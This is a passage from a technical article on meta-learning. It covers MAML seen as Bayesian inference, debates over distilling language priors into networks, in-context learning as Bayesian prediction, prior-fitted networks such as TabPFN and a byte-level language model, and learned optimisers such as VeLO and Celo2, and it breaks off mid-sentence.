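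In linear regression the correspondence is exact, and a model with one weight φ is enough to derive it. Suppose the training loss is

$$\ell(\phi) = \tfrac12\lambda(\phi-\phi^*)^2$$

where φ* is the value that fits the data best and λ is the curvature. Gradient descent starts from the learned value θ and takes steps of size α. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to φ* by 1 − αλ, which lies between 0 and 1 if the steps are small enough. After k steps,

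$$\phi_k-\phi^* = (1-\alpha\lambda)^k\,(\theta-\phi^*)$$

Now take a Bayesian learner whose prior for φ is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with its centre at θ and variance q. If the training loss stands for the improbability of the data, the most probable weight is the one that minimises the loss plus a penalty for distance from θ:

$$\tfrac12\lambda(\phi-\phi^*)^2+\frac{(\phi-\theta)^2}{2q}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

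$$\phi_{\text{Bayes}}-\phi^*=\frac{\theta-\phi^*}{1+\lambda q}$$

The two learners end up at the same weight if

$$q=\frac{(1-\alpha\lambda)^{-k}-1}{\lambda}$$

So k steps of gradient descent from θ give exactly the answer of a Bayesian learner with this prior. Grant and colleagues state the result for any number of weights, with a matrix in place of q. MAML's outer loop can also be read as Bayesian, since it adjusts θ, the centre of the prior, to make the test data of the training tasks as probable as possible. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from data. MAML approximates it by using the single best setting of the weights for each task, whereas a full calculation would average over all the settings that remain plausible given the data.

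This prior is strange because, by the formula for q, it weakens with more training on the same data, whereas an ordinary prior loses influence only as data is added. In the previous section's example with two tasks, the step size was 0.2 and the first task had curvature 1. For that task, q is 0.25 after one step, which is a fairly strong prior. It rises to 8.3 after ten steps and about 70,000 after fifty, which is effectively no prior. The prior also differs between tasks. For the second task, with curvature 4, q is 1 after one step, even though the starting point and step size are the same.

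The proof assumes a linear model, squared error and plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. An LSTM that predicts symbols meets none of these conditions. For such networks, Grant and colleagues interpret the weights after a few steps as the most probable weights given the data and some implicit prior, but the theory doesn't specify which prior.

Even if the theorem covered LSTMs, its prior would still be a single-peaked distribution over weights, while the prior that McCoy and Griffiths wrote is a distribution over languages that gives some probability to every short rule. Whether the two match depends on which languages the network produces when its weights are near their initial values, and the derivation does not ensure that those languages follow the distribution used in meta-training. Learning an explicit distribution over weights would close part of the gap between the two priors.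 Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) learn one from a collection of datasets in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, but it is still a prior over weights.

### Counters in place of simplicity

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* whether the networks acquire a preference for simple languages. They agree with Grant and colleagues that MAML learns a prior, but see no reason why it should be the intended one. They propose instead that meta-training builds useful mechanisms, such as a counter, into the weights, and that these speed up later learning.

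The two explanations make different predictions. For the strings "a, aa, aaa", a learner that prefers short descriptions chooses the open-ended rule, because listing the three strings takes longer. If meta-training gives networks a bias towards the kind of language they see most, meta-training on mostly complicated languages should make them generalise worse. Goodale and colleagues generated 5,000 languages, with description lengths spread evenly from 0 to 100 bits, and varied how often the outer loop drew simple or complicated ones. They then trained the networks on nine target languages. Whether the outer loop had favoured simple or complicated languages made no clear difference. All the meta-trained networks did much better than networks without meta-training.

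Next they meta-trained on a single language, changing only which symbols stood for which between episodes. If MAML passes on its training distribution as a prior, this should work very badly, because the prior would put all its probability on one language. Meta-training hardly helped when the language needed only a fixed amount of memory, as "any number of a's" does. But a single language that needs memory that grows with the string, such as AnBn or balanced brackets, produced networks that matched or beat those trained on 5,000 languages.

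The last comparison used GRUs, recurrent networks much like LSTMs except that, according to earlier work, they can't learn to count without limit. Meta-training on the same data didn't help the GRUs. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the LSTMs learned to count during meta-training and reused this ability on new languages. Raghu and colleagues found similar reuse of visual features in image networks.

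I would put the most weight on the comparison of simple and complicated languages, though it has gaps.

Every target language had a short, open-ended rule, so a preference for complicated languages would not have helped on any of them. The networks' scores measure how well they learned each target, and a preference between two rules that both fit the data might not affect those scores. The "complicated" setting was also less extreme than its name suggests, because description lengths stopped at 100 bits. The GRU result fits either explanation, since a network that can't count also can't hold a prior in favour of counting languages. Goodale and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look inside the LSTMs for counters.

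McCoy and Griffiths anticipated part of this objection. They considered that the distilled bias might be useful without being the intended one, and tested this by changing the prior. They meta-trained some networks on languages without recursion (the "plus" primitive) and others on languages without synchrony. On eight test languages that require recursion but not synchrony, only the networks meta-trained without recursion did much worse. On eight that require both, removing either primitive hurt performance about equally.

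The pattern was less consistent in English. McCoy and Griffiths had expected synchrony to increase priming, the tendency to expect a sentence similar to the one before. Meta-trained networks did show more priming than ordinary ones, but networks meta-trained without synchrony showed just as much, so synchrony did not explain the increase. McCoy and Griffiths conclude that distillation reliably passes on the target bias within the range of the meta-training languages and has less predictable effects outside it.

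These experiments show that the choice of languages affects what the network learns easily. They don't show whether the network acquired a prior or a set of mechanisms, because mechanisms could also explain the results, since a network doesn't need a counter to learn languages without recursion. A prior determines which hypotheses are available and how probable each one is. McCoy and Griffiths changed which hypotheses were available and found the effects they predicted, at least on formal languages. Goodale and colleagues found almost no effect when they changed the probabilities. The bias that McCoy and Griffiths set out to install, a preference for short descriptions, concerns the probabilities.

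### Longer training and longer strings

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the first group of critics, arguing that the method doesn't install a prior in the usual sense. When the meta-trained network learns a new language, it minimises only its prediction error, and no term in the loss penalises improbable rules more than probable ones. The starting weights are a single hypothesis, and the network stays near them only because training is short.

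McCoy and Griffiths' code makes between 6 and 15 passes through the strings of a new language, depending on how many there are. Well and colleagues ran it for 55 passes on ten strings. The error on the training strings kept falling while the error on new strings rose, and other training schedules gave the same result. They report this overfitting in all 56 languages, though it was much easier to detect in some than in others. For one language, only six of the 13,717 different strings in the test set were among the ten training strings. For another, "a" and "aa" made up nearly 96% of the test set, and the network had trained on both, so a network that had memorised them would appear to have generalised.

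Grant and colleagues' formula predicts something like this, since q grows with every step, so overfitting after long training is compatible with early stopping acting as a prior. The 55 passes also involve at least 55 updates, and the outer loop had never tested a copy after more than 20. But Well and colleagues can answer that if stopping early supplies the prior, then the number of steps is part of the prior, and neither MAML nor the Bayesian model determines that number. A Bayesian learner doesn't lose its prior by computing for longer. Anyone who relies on a distilled bias has to control how long the network trains afterwards.

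Their other experiment addresses a limit of the F-score. The 25 most probable strings in AnBn are those with n from 1 to 25, so the score doesn't measure performance on longer strings. Well and colleagues took one of the 40 meta-trained networks that McCoy and Griffiths had published, trained it on AnBn and checked whether it predicted the end of each string in the right place, for every n up to 1,000.

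| Training strings | Largest n in training | F-score | Error on new strings (best possible 0.273) | Largest n with the right ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.327 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.291 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.306 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.296 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 0.295 | 45 |

With 1,000 training strings the network has a perfect F-score, but beyond n = 38 it predicts the end of the string too early, and the error grows with n. Yang and Piantadosi's learner finds the rule from the same number of strings and is right for every n. An LSTM can represent the rule exactly, so the failure isn't due to the architecture.

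The first row of the table doesn't look like memorisation, although Well and colleagues describe the network as overfitting. After training on ten strings, none with n above 4, the network put the ending in the right place up to n = 51. It must have had something like a counter from the start, which fits Goodale and colleagues' explanation. The counter was slightly inaccurate, and training on a hundred thousand strings did not correct it.

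McCoy and Griffiths could reply that such long strings lie outside the meta-training range, where they claim less. In AnBn, a string with n above 38 turns up about once in five million. But the table also shows that the error on new strings is still 8% above the best possible value after 100,000 examples. Very long strings are too rare to account for that, so the network's probabilities must be wrong for common strings too. And a learner with a prior over rules would have no trouble with long strings, because the same rule covers n = 4 and n = 400.

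### A head start or a way of learning

McCoy and Griffiths commented on a draft of Well and colleagues' critique, but do not appear to have published a reply. Their own paper does contain an answer to the charge that they have merely found good starting weights. They distinguish "prior-training", their name for what distillation does, from the pre-training of language models. Pre-training gives a network information it can use later and affects its inductive bias only as a by-product, whereas prior-training optimises how the network learns.

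The preprint contrasts the single 21-kilobyte program that generated all the languages for prior-training with the hundreds of gigabytes of text typically used in pre-training. McCoy and Griffiths also pooled the 25,000 formal languages into one dataset and pre-trained the same LSTM on it in the ordinary way. This worked substantially worse than MAML, so the benefit depends on an outer loop that scores the network after it has learned, not on exposure to the languages alone.

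That is a good argument against the view that MAML is only pre-training. It doesn't settle whether the network has the intended prior, because an outer loop that rewards fast learning would also reward a ready-made counter. Well and colleagues' point about the loss function doesn't settle it either, because if a network drew the same conclusions as the Bayesian model from the same data, it would matter little whether a prior appeared in its loss.

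### Comparing a network with the prior it should have

The direct test is to give both learners the same ambiguous data and compare their predictions. For example, after training a network on "a, aa, aaa", researchers could compare the probability it gives to "aaaa" with the value that follows from the written prior. The 56 test languages include both the open-ended rule and the three-string list. Finding the exact Bayesian answer takes too much computation for most formal languages, but it is feasible for smaller problems.

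*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) made such a comparison using the "number game", in which a hidden program produces some numbers between 1 and 100 and the learner judges which others it might produce. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, the number 20 seems likely and 53 doesn't, but the reverse is true after 60, 52, 57 and 55. The Bayesian model for this game has 5,084 hypotheses, such as "even numbers", "multiples of 10" or "everything from 50 to 60", which is few enough for a computer to sum over them all.

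Lake and colleagues sampled 100,000 small problems from the model and trained a Transformer to answer them in context. They then gave the model and the Transformer 51 new sets of numbers and asked about every number from 1 to 100. The correlation between the two sets of 5,100 answers was 0.997. This is much better evidence that the network has the specified prior than a high score on the task, because a network with a merely helpful bias would not be expected to match the model's probabilities so closely. Learning in context also removes the problem of early stopping, because the Transformer takes no training steps on a new problem.

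The match may be less close in larger problems. In a second study, on logical concepts, the Transformer predicted people's answers considerably better than the Bayesian model it was imitating, so the two can't have been giving the same answers. Further training also changes the prior, and Lake and colleagues make use of this. They trained the Transformer further on people's answers in the number game, which raised the correlation between its answers and people's from 0.65 to 0.81 on number sets held back from that training. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model favours "multiples of 6", which most people miss or find unconvincing, and after the extra training the network largely stops favouring it too.

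## Training on invented languages so that a model learns real ones in context

Lake and colleagues' Transformer closely reproduced a Bayesian model of the number game without training on the new problems. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, applied the same approach to text. They trained a network only on bytes from random programs and then gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages. Its predictions improved steadily as it read, although its weights stayed fixed. McCoy and Griffiths tried to put a prior into a network's starting weights, but it is still unclear which prior they got. For a network that learns in context, a short derivation shows which prior the training rewards.

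### What log loss rewards

Suppose a program picks a task τ with probability ψ(τ), and the task produces a sequence x with probability P(x | τ). The network reads the sequence one symbol at a time and gives a probability to every possible next symbol. Its log loss is −log q(x), where q(x) is the product of the probabilities it gave to the symbols that actually came next. The network never receives τ, so its training data are simply sequences from the mixture

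$$\xi(x)=\sum_\tau \psi(\tau)\,P(x\mid\tau)$$

The average loss over this mixture is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log q(x)] = \mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \xi(x)] + \sum_x \xi(x)\log\frac{\xi(x)}{q(x)}$$

The network can't affect the expectation of −log ξ(x). The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ξ and q, which is never negative and equals zero only if q = ξ. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts exactly as the mixture does. Dividing the probability of a sequence by the probability of everything before its last symbol gives the prediction for that symbol:

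$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid \tau,x_{<t})$$

This is Bayesian prediction. The learner averages the predictions that follow from each possible task, weighting each task by its probability given the data so far. The prior is ψ, the distribution from which the program drew the training tasks. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such networks as amortising Bayesian inference, because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes little computation.

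Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review the conditions for this result in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. The network must be large enough to represent ξ, and training must reach the minimum. Even then, the result covers only sequences that the training tasks can produce.

### Two sets of coins

Coins make the role of the prior easy to see. Suppose one network trains on coins whose probability of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and another trains only on coins with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, in equal numbers. After h heads and t tails, the ideal uniform learner gives the next head a probability of

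$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

For the two-coin learner, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the odds after h heads and t tails are 4 to the power h − t. After three heads the odds are 64 to 1, and the learner predicts another head with probability (64 × 0.8 + 0.2)/65, or about 0.79. The uniform learner predicts 0.8, so the two learners' predictions are nearly the same after three heads.

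A fair coin does:

| Flips so far | Uniform learner | Two-coin learner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 51 heads, 49 tails | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 49 heads, 51 tails | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 501 heads, 499 tails | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The two-coin learner predicts heads with probability 0.76 whenever heads lead by two, however long the sequence. Its predictions get worse with more data, because the lead of one side tends to grow with the number of flips. After a thousand flips of a fair coin, the typical lead is about 25, so the learner assigns nearly all its probability to one of its two coins. Its average log loss is then about 1.32 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for guessing 0.5 every time.

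This narrow prior does help on the coins it covers. The review by Genewein and colleagues gives a general bound on a Bayesian learner's total extra loss from not knowing the task, which is at most log₂(1/ψ(τ)) bits on average over sequences from that task. For the two-coin learner, the bound is one bit, however long the sequence. The uniform learner's extra loss is about four bits over a thousand flips of the 0.8 coin. In the ideal case, choosing the training coins sets the prior exactly, and so also determines which coins the learner will be confidently wrong about.

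After training, a prompt can adapt a model to some new priors but not others. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained an LSTM and a Transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then searched for short prompts that would adapt them to other coins. For a single coin with a bias of 0.2, a prompt of six vectors that correspond to no actual flip made the predictions optimal, but the best sequence of six real flips did not. For the two-coin mixture, no prompt was good enough and lengthening it to 25 vectors did not help, but retraining the weights worked. The theory predicts that prompting will fail here, because a uniform prior updated on any flips has a single peak and the two-coin prior has two.

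On small problems, trained networks come very close to exact Bayesian prediction. Genewein and colleagues' 2026 review describes LSTMs whose predictions matched the exact Bayesian ones for coin flips, and whose internal states tracked the counts of heads and tails. LSTMs and Transformers also matched the exact algorithm for a harder family of sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. These networks had trained on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024, the LSTMs' predictions got somewhat worse and the Transformers failed badly, while the exact algorithm works at any length. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift, on average, as it reads further data generated from them. The review reports that Falck and colleagues tested large language models and found that several leading ones systematically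 broke this rule.

### When there are too few tasks

A designer may want the uniform learner but have only a finite list of coins to train on. The derivation still holds, but the prior now covers only those coins, so the ideal network will identify which coin it has been given and recall the stored answer. A network that reaches the lowest training loss would therefore fail on new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that real networks can solve tasks outside their training list if the list is long enough. Each task was a linear function, and a Transformer had to predict outputs after seeing some input-output pairs. They varied the number of tasks while keeping the total number of training sequences fixed. With up to about 64 tasks, the network closely matched a Bayesian learner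 whose prior is the training list, and it could not solve new tasks. Above a threshold, about 2,900 tasks for their small networks, it solved new tasks too, by departing from that Bayesian learner's predictions on the training tasks.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds the same shift from memorising to generalising, both for linear regression and for drawing balls from urns. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a sharp threshold in task diversity that doesn't depend on which tasks the test uses. However, a large number of training tasks isn't sufficient if they cover too little of the space of possible tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of the space of linear functions the training tasks covered. The network learned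 in context only for functions like those it had trained on when coverage was narrow, but generalised to the entire space when coverage was wide.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied how a small Transformer changes during training. They trained it on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain used ten symbols and was defined by a table of probabilities, and the training sequences came from K fixed tables. The model can memorise these tables, but it then has to work out which one produced a sequence and look up the stored probabilities. It can also generalise by counting which symbols followed which in the sequence it is reading, a method that works even for tables that were not in its training data.

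With few tables the network memorised, and with very many it learned to generalise and kept doing so. In between, it first learned to generalise and later lost the ability, because storing the tables lowered the training loss further. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to competition between two circuits inside the network, in which the one that forms faster dominates. They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity. With more tables than that, the network can't store them reliably, so memorising never takes over. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a related pattern in a simplified mathematical model, where test loss rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100.

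These results suggest that better optimisation does not always bring a network closer to the intended prior. If the list of training tasks is finite, it brings the network closer to a prior over that list. Generalisation then depends on the network being too small, or the training too short, to memorise the list. A designer who can generate unlimited new tasks avoids this problem.

### How much training the Bayesian ideal needs

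Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, estimate how close a network gets after a finite amount of such training. Their tasks are regression problems from a mixture of families, such as straight lines and various curves, and they measure squared error. A network's average error is then the sum of two quantities:

$$R = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}$$

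The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's predictions and the ideal Bayesian ones. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that the Bayesian learner itself still has after reading the examples in the prompt, so further training can't reduce it. For a simplified Transformer, and leaving out logarithmic factors, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that

$$\text{Bayes gap} \;\lesssim\; m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac1N$$

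N is the number of training prompts, each with its own randomly chosen function, and p is the number of examples per prompt. The network computes m features, each example contains d values, and α describes how smoothly the Bayesian prediction depends on the data. A network with more features can imitate the Bayesian learner more closely but needs more training examples, pN in total. Because of the 1/N term, longer prompts can't fully compensate for too few prompts.

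They also prove that uncertainty about which family a task belongs to shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, if each example gives some evidence against the wrong families. For example, the two-coin learner's odds quadruple each time the lead of heads over tails grows by one. After a few examples, most of the remaining error comes from the difficulty of the task itself.

In experiments with a GPT-2 network, the gap shrank as either N or p increased. A formula with both quantities explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only N or only p explained 3% and 2%, respectively. This is not a very demanding test, because the data pooled runs in which both quantities varied. The theory has a narrower scope than the paper's title suggests. Its bound on the gap applies to a network that gives every example equal weight, in problems where the order of the examples doesn't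 matter, which isn't true of text. It also assumes that training finds the best-fitting weights. One theorem limits how much the gap can grow when the inputs change after training, but only if the distribution of tasks stays the same, so it doesn't cover a two-coin learner given a fair coin.

### Random tables

Prior-fitted networks put this approach to practical use. The designers write a program that generates artificial datasets, train a Transformer to predict held-out values in them, and then give it a real dataset as context without changing its weights. The best-known series, TabPFN, reads table rows with known labels and predicts the labels of other rows. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first version trained on data from random neural networks and structural causal models, and later ones mostly on causal models alone. A structural causal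 model is a graph of variables in which a formula computes each variable from its parents, usually with noise. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that TabPFN's estimates of its own uncertainty also depend closely on this designed prior.

The current version is Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), released on 14 September. It has 220 million parameters and can handle a million rows and 6,000 columns, up from 1,000 rows and 100 columns in the first TabPFN. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, it led Google's TabFM by 84 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 62% of comparisons, and took a tenth of the time. A variant that uses extra computation at prediction time ranks first of 89 methods.

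TabArena splits each dataset at random, which suits a network whose training tasks were also split at random. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tested harder cases on 142 datasets, including grouped ones, where the test rows might come from a hospital that does not appear in the training rows. The tabular networks of the time performed best on small datasets and random splits, but conventional methods beat them on grouped data and very large tables.

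Prior Labs, some of whose staff had worked on that benchmark, responded by changing the prior. The generator now also produces grouped tables, with the test rows in a different group from the training rows. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional method on grouped datasets of up to 100,000 rows, but conventional neural networks still did better when very large tables were included. The new version also has a wider network and encodes cells differently, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new prior. Still, the new prior is a good example of correcting a model's weakness by adding a kind of task to its training.

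### Random programs that emit bytes

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich extended the method to language with their Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM). Each of its invented "languages" is a structural causal model that runs through time. The generator builds one as follows:

1. It creates between 8 and 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1, and gives each node two or more parents at random.
2. It gives each node a random formula from one of six families, including polynomials, decision trees and small neural networks.
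3. At each time step the nodes compute new values from their parents' values, with a little random noise. A few nodes update only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often still, and so carry information over longer stretches.
4. Eight of the nodes each contribute one bit, depending on whether their value is above or below zero. The eight bits make one byte.

The other nodes are hidden, so a predictor has to infer their state from the bytes. The generator makes a new language for every training sequence, so the network cannot rely on memorising a fixed set of languages. The network has 295 million parameters and trained on 150 billion bytes. The sequences grew from about a thousand bytes to about a million over six stages, for a total of roughly 37 million sequences, each in a different language. Fewer than 5,000 of these sequences were a million bytes long.

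Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then fixed the weights and gave the network Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Guessing uniformly among all possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, or about 200,000 English words, the network's loss was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. The languages can't be ranked by difficulty from these figures, because a character takes one byte in English and about three in Hindi or Chinese. The network's predictions are still worse than those of ordinary language models trained on trillions of tokens.

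The network also learned some regularities of numbers. Given the numerals from 2 upwards, it learned to continue the count exactly, first for steps without a carry and later for steps with one, such as 1999 to 2000. After 8,192 examples of comparing two three-digit numbers, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, and 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. It was right 62% to 93% of the time when judging whether a sum exceeded a third number, again depending on how close the sum was to that number.

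The network was less successful on sequences with arithmetic rules. On a sequence that marks which whole numbers are prime, its loss fell to 0.28 bits per symbol near one million. A predictor that uses only the average density of primes would have a loss of 0.37. Ruling out even numbers would lower that to about 0.30, and also ruling out multiples of three would lower it to about 0.25, so reaching 0.28 requires little more than simple repeating patterns. The network did no better than guessing on the binary digits of π, although a short program can produce them.

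The comparison with standard compression programs used six other kinds of data. A good predictor makes a good compressor, since probable symbols can have short codes. The table gives bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Data | gzip | PPMd | PFLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 2.40 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| Molecules | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Proteins | 4.44 | 4.13 | 3.89 |
| DNA | 2.25 | 2.09 | 1.94 |
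| Piano music | 3.93 | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Speech | 6.35 | 4.90 | 4.18 |

PFLM had the lowest figure every time. On DNA this means little, because random guessing among four letters takes only 2 bits per letter. The figures also leave out the size of the network, which is far larger than the files it compresses. They are evidence that the network learns quickly from context, but not that it would be a useful compressor.

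### How much the prior owes to real language

PFLM's weights were never trained on real text, but real text influenced the prior. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of the training generator, such as the number of nodes and the amount of noise, by how well the resulting networks transferred to natural language. In effect, they ran another outer loop by hand and used real language to evaluate it. The settings are a few numerical ranges, which can't encode a vocabulary or a grammar but can favour programs with about the right amount of memory and repetition. Wikipedia is therefore not an entirely new test for PFLM. Music, proteins and speech are closer to new tests, if they weren't used to choose the settings.

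The choice also affects the explanation of why the method works. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich show that sequences from their generator resemble natural text in several statistics, including how unevenly they use different bytes and how strongly distant bytes depend on each other. But they measured this with the settings that matched text best and trained the network with the settings that transferred best, so the resemblance may matter less than it appears to.

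Researchers also cannot check directly whether PFLM has the prior it was trained on, because computing the exact Bayesian prediction would require averaging over every possible graph and formula.

### Training on music and grammars first

An older way to use non-linguistic data is to train a model on it first and then on real language in the ordinary way. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues did this with small GPT-2 models in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026). They trained the models first on artificial grammars, piano music, protein sequences or cellular automata (rows of cells that change by a fixed local rule), and then on English, Dutch and Chinese text.

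The best of these models needed about 60% as many tokens, counting both stages, as a model trained on language alone to reach the same loss. But none of the non-linguistic data reliably improved scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge. A first stage on English Wikipedia raised those scores by a little over one percentage point and lowered the loss much more than any of the non-linguistic data did. The language results for PFLM are all prediction scores, so they don't show whether it would do better on such tests.

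Three results give some reason to doubt that learning to learn produced the savings. The artificial sentences all came from a single grammar, so the network did not need to infer a new language from each sequence. The cellular automata followed about 1,800 different rules, which the network did have to infer, yet the grammar data lowered the loss on real text at least as much. Making the artificial words as unevenly distributed as real ones had no effect, although this unevenness is one of the statistics on which PFLM's prior resembles language. Veitsman and colleagues also found a small improvement after training on random numbers, which contain nothing to learn, so part of the benefit may come simply from weights that are easier to train.

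## Learned update rules, from learned optimisers to DiscoRL

Meta-SGD learns part of the update rule, the step size for each weight. Other methods replace the whole rule with a small neural network. Such a rule can in principle train any model, so the biases it picks up on small practice tasks may affect every later model trained with it.

### A network that computes the weight changes

Engineers train most large models with Adam or one of its variants. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares, and (leaving out some small corrections) changes the weight by

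$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}$$

If the gradient stays the same, m/√v is 1 or −1, and the weight moves by η at every step whether the gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. People worked out this formula by hand. A learned optimiser takes in much the same quantities but replaces the formula with a network U, whose own weights ω are the meta-parameters:

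$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - U_\omega(g_t, m_t, v_t, \ldots)$$

Here g is the current gradient. The same small network runs separately for each weight of the model, so it can train models of any size.

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the modern version in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016). Their U was an LSTM, whose memory replaced the running averages. It beat hand-designed optimisers on tasks like those it had trained on, and on slightly larger networks. It stopped working when they changed the function that each unit of the network being trained applies to its input.

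Training U is difficult because each score requires a training run. MAML differentiates through one inner step, but a learned optimiser may take thousands, and the derivative then contains a product with one factor per step. A factor of 1.1 grows to about 10⁴¹ over a thousand steps, and a factor of 0.9 shrinks to about 10⁻⁴⁶. Many researchers therefore use evolution strategies, which need no derivatives. The program adds random noise ε to the meta-parameters in one run, subtracts it in another, and compares the losses:

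$$\hat g = \frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2}\big[L(\omega+\epsilon)-L(\omega-\epsilon)\big]$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The average of this quantity over many draws of ε is the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of L.

### What 4,000 TPU-months bought

In the largest attempt so far, Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022) trained an optimiser, *VeLO*, on a very wide range of small problems, including image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and other learned optimisers. For each block of weights, an LSTM generates the parameters of a tiny network with four units per layer, which then computes the change for each weight in the block. The LSTM's inputs include the training loss and the fraction of the run already completed. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

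VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test problems, which were similar to the training ones. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat a strong hand-designed optimiser, whose settings Metz and colleagues had chosen from a thousand trials, on over 85% of the problems.

VeLO's outer loop scored only the training loss at the end of each run. Without being programmed to, the optimiser learned to increase its step sizes at the start and reduce them later. The loss could level off or even rise in the middle of a run, since only the final loss counted, and it often fell steeply just before the end.

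The failures came outside the range of the meta-training:

- Size. Performance fell behind hand-designed optimisers above about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion, VeLO was unstable and did worse than an untuned rival that used a quarter as much data per step.
- Length. Meta-training covered runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a model that predicts properties of crystals, VeLO was far better than the tuned alternative up to about 150,000 steps, but from 200,000 its results got worse in absolute terms.
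- Starting point. VeLO had only ever started from random weights. When it took over a model that another optimiser had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately.
- Type of problem. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

The jump in loss matters for anyone who wants to fine-tune a model with VeLO, because fine-tuning always starts from trained weights.

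Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, disputed the successes as well. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers, left at their default settings, on four larger problems. VeLO had the lowest training loss on one of the four. On ImageNet its training loss was 0.105, against 0.047 for Adam. They also found that VeLO's results depend a good deal on one setting, the planned number of steps. With a plan for 75% of the time allowed, VeLO reached the target training loss in time when predicting advertising clicks but not when predicting properties of molecules. With a plan for all of the time, it reached the target only for the molecules.

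In Rezk and colleagues' comparison, VeLO won only on the molecule problem. Metz and colleagues had reported that problem as the only one of their six larger problems on which VeLO lost to Adam, but they had tuned Adam, and Rezk and colleagues had not. The results of these comparisons therefore depend heavily on how much effort went into tuning the competing optimiser.

### Learning less of the rule

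VeLO's successors need very little compute to train. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours, and its optimiser beat tuned hand-designed ones on a varied set of new tasks. But Celo learned its own schedule of step sizes, which did not generalise to large models. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) therefore lets the user set the step size. Its network determines only the relative changes within each block of weights, because the program rescales the network's output to a standard size before applying it.

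Meta-training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, with 8-by-8-pixel images and runs of at most 2,000 steps. The resulting optimiser could train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks used in meta-training. It also trained an image model for 50,000 steps, reaching VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps as VeLO took.

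Part of Celo2's performance comes from hand-designed methods. It uses an operation from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser, to make the changes to a weight matrix more even across directions, and it uses Adam for some weights. Without these additions, the learned rule still trained a 124-million-parameter language model stably, but less well.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, worked on the problem of long runs. An outer loop that always starts from random weights gives an optimiser plenty of practice with the beginning of a run and little with the later part, where its errors have built up. Their method, ELO, saves the model at the point of lowest loss and often starts the next run there. This made meta-training unstable, so the learned optimiser begins by imitating a hand-designed expert. The loss at each step is

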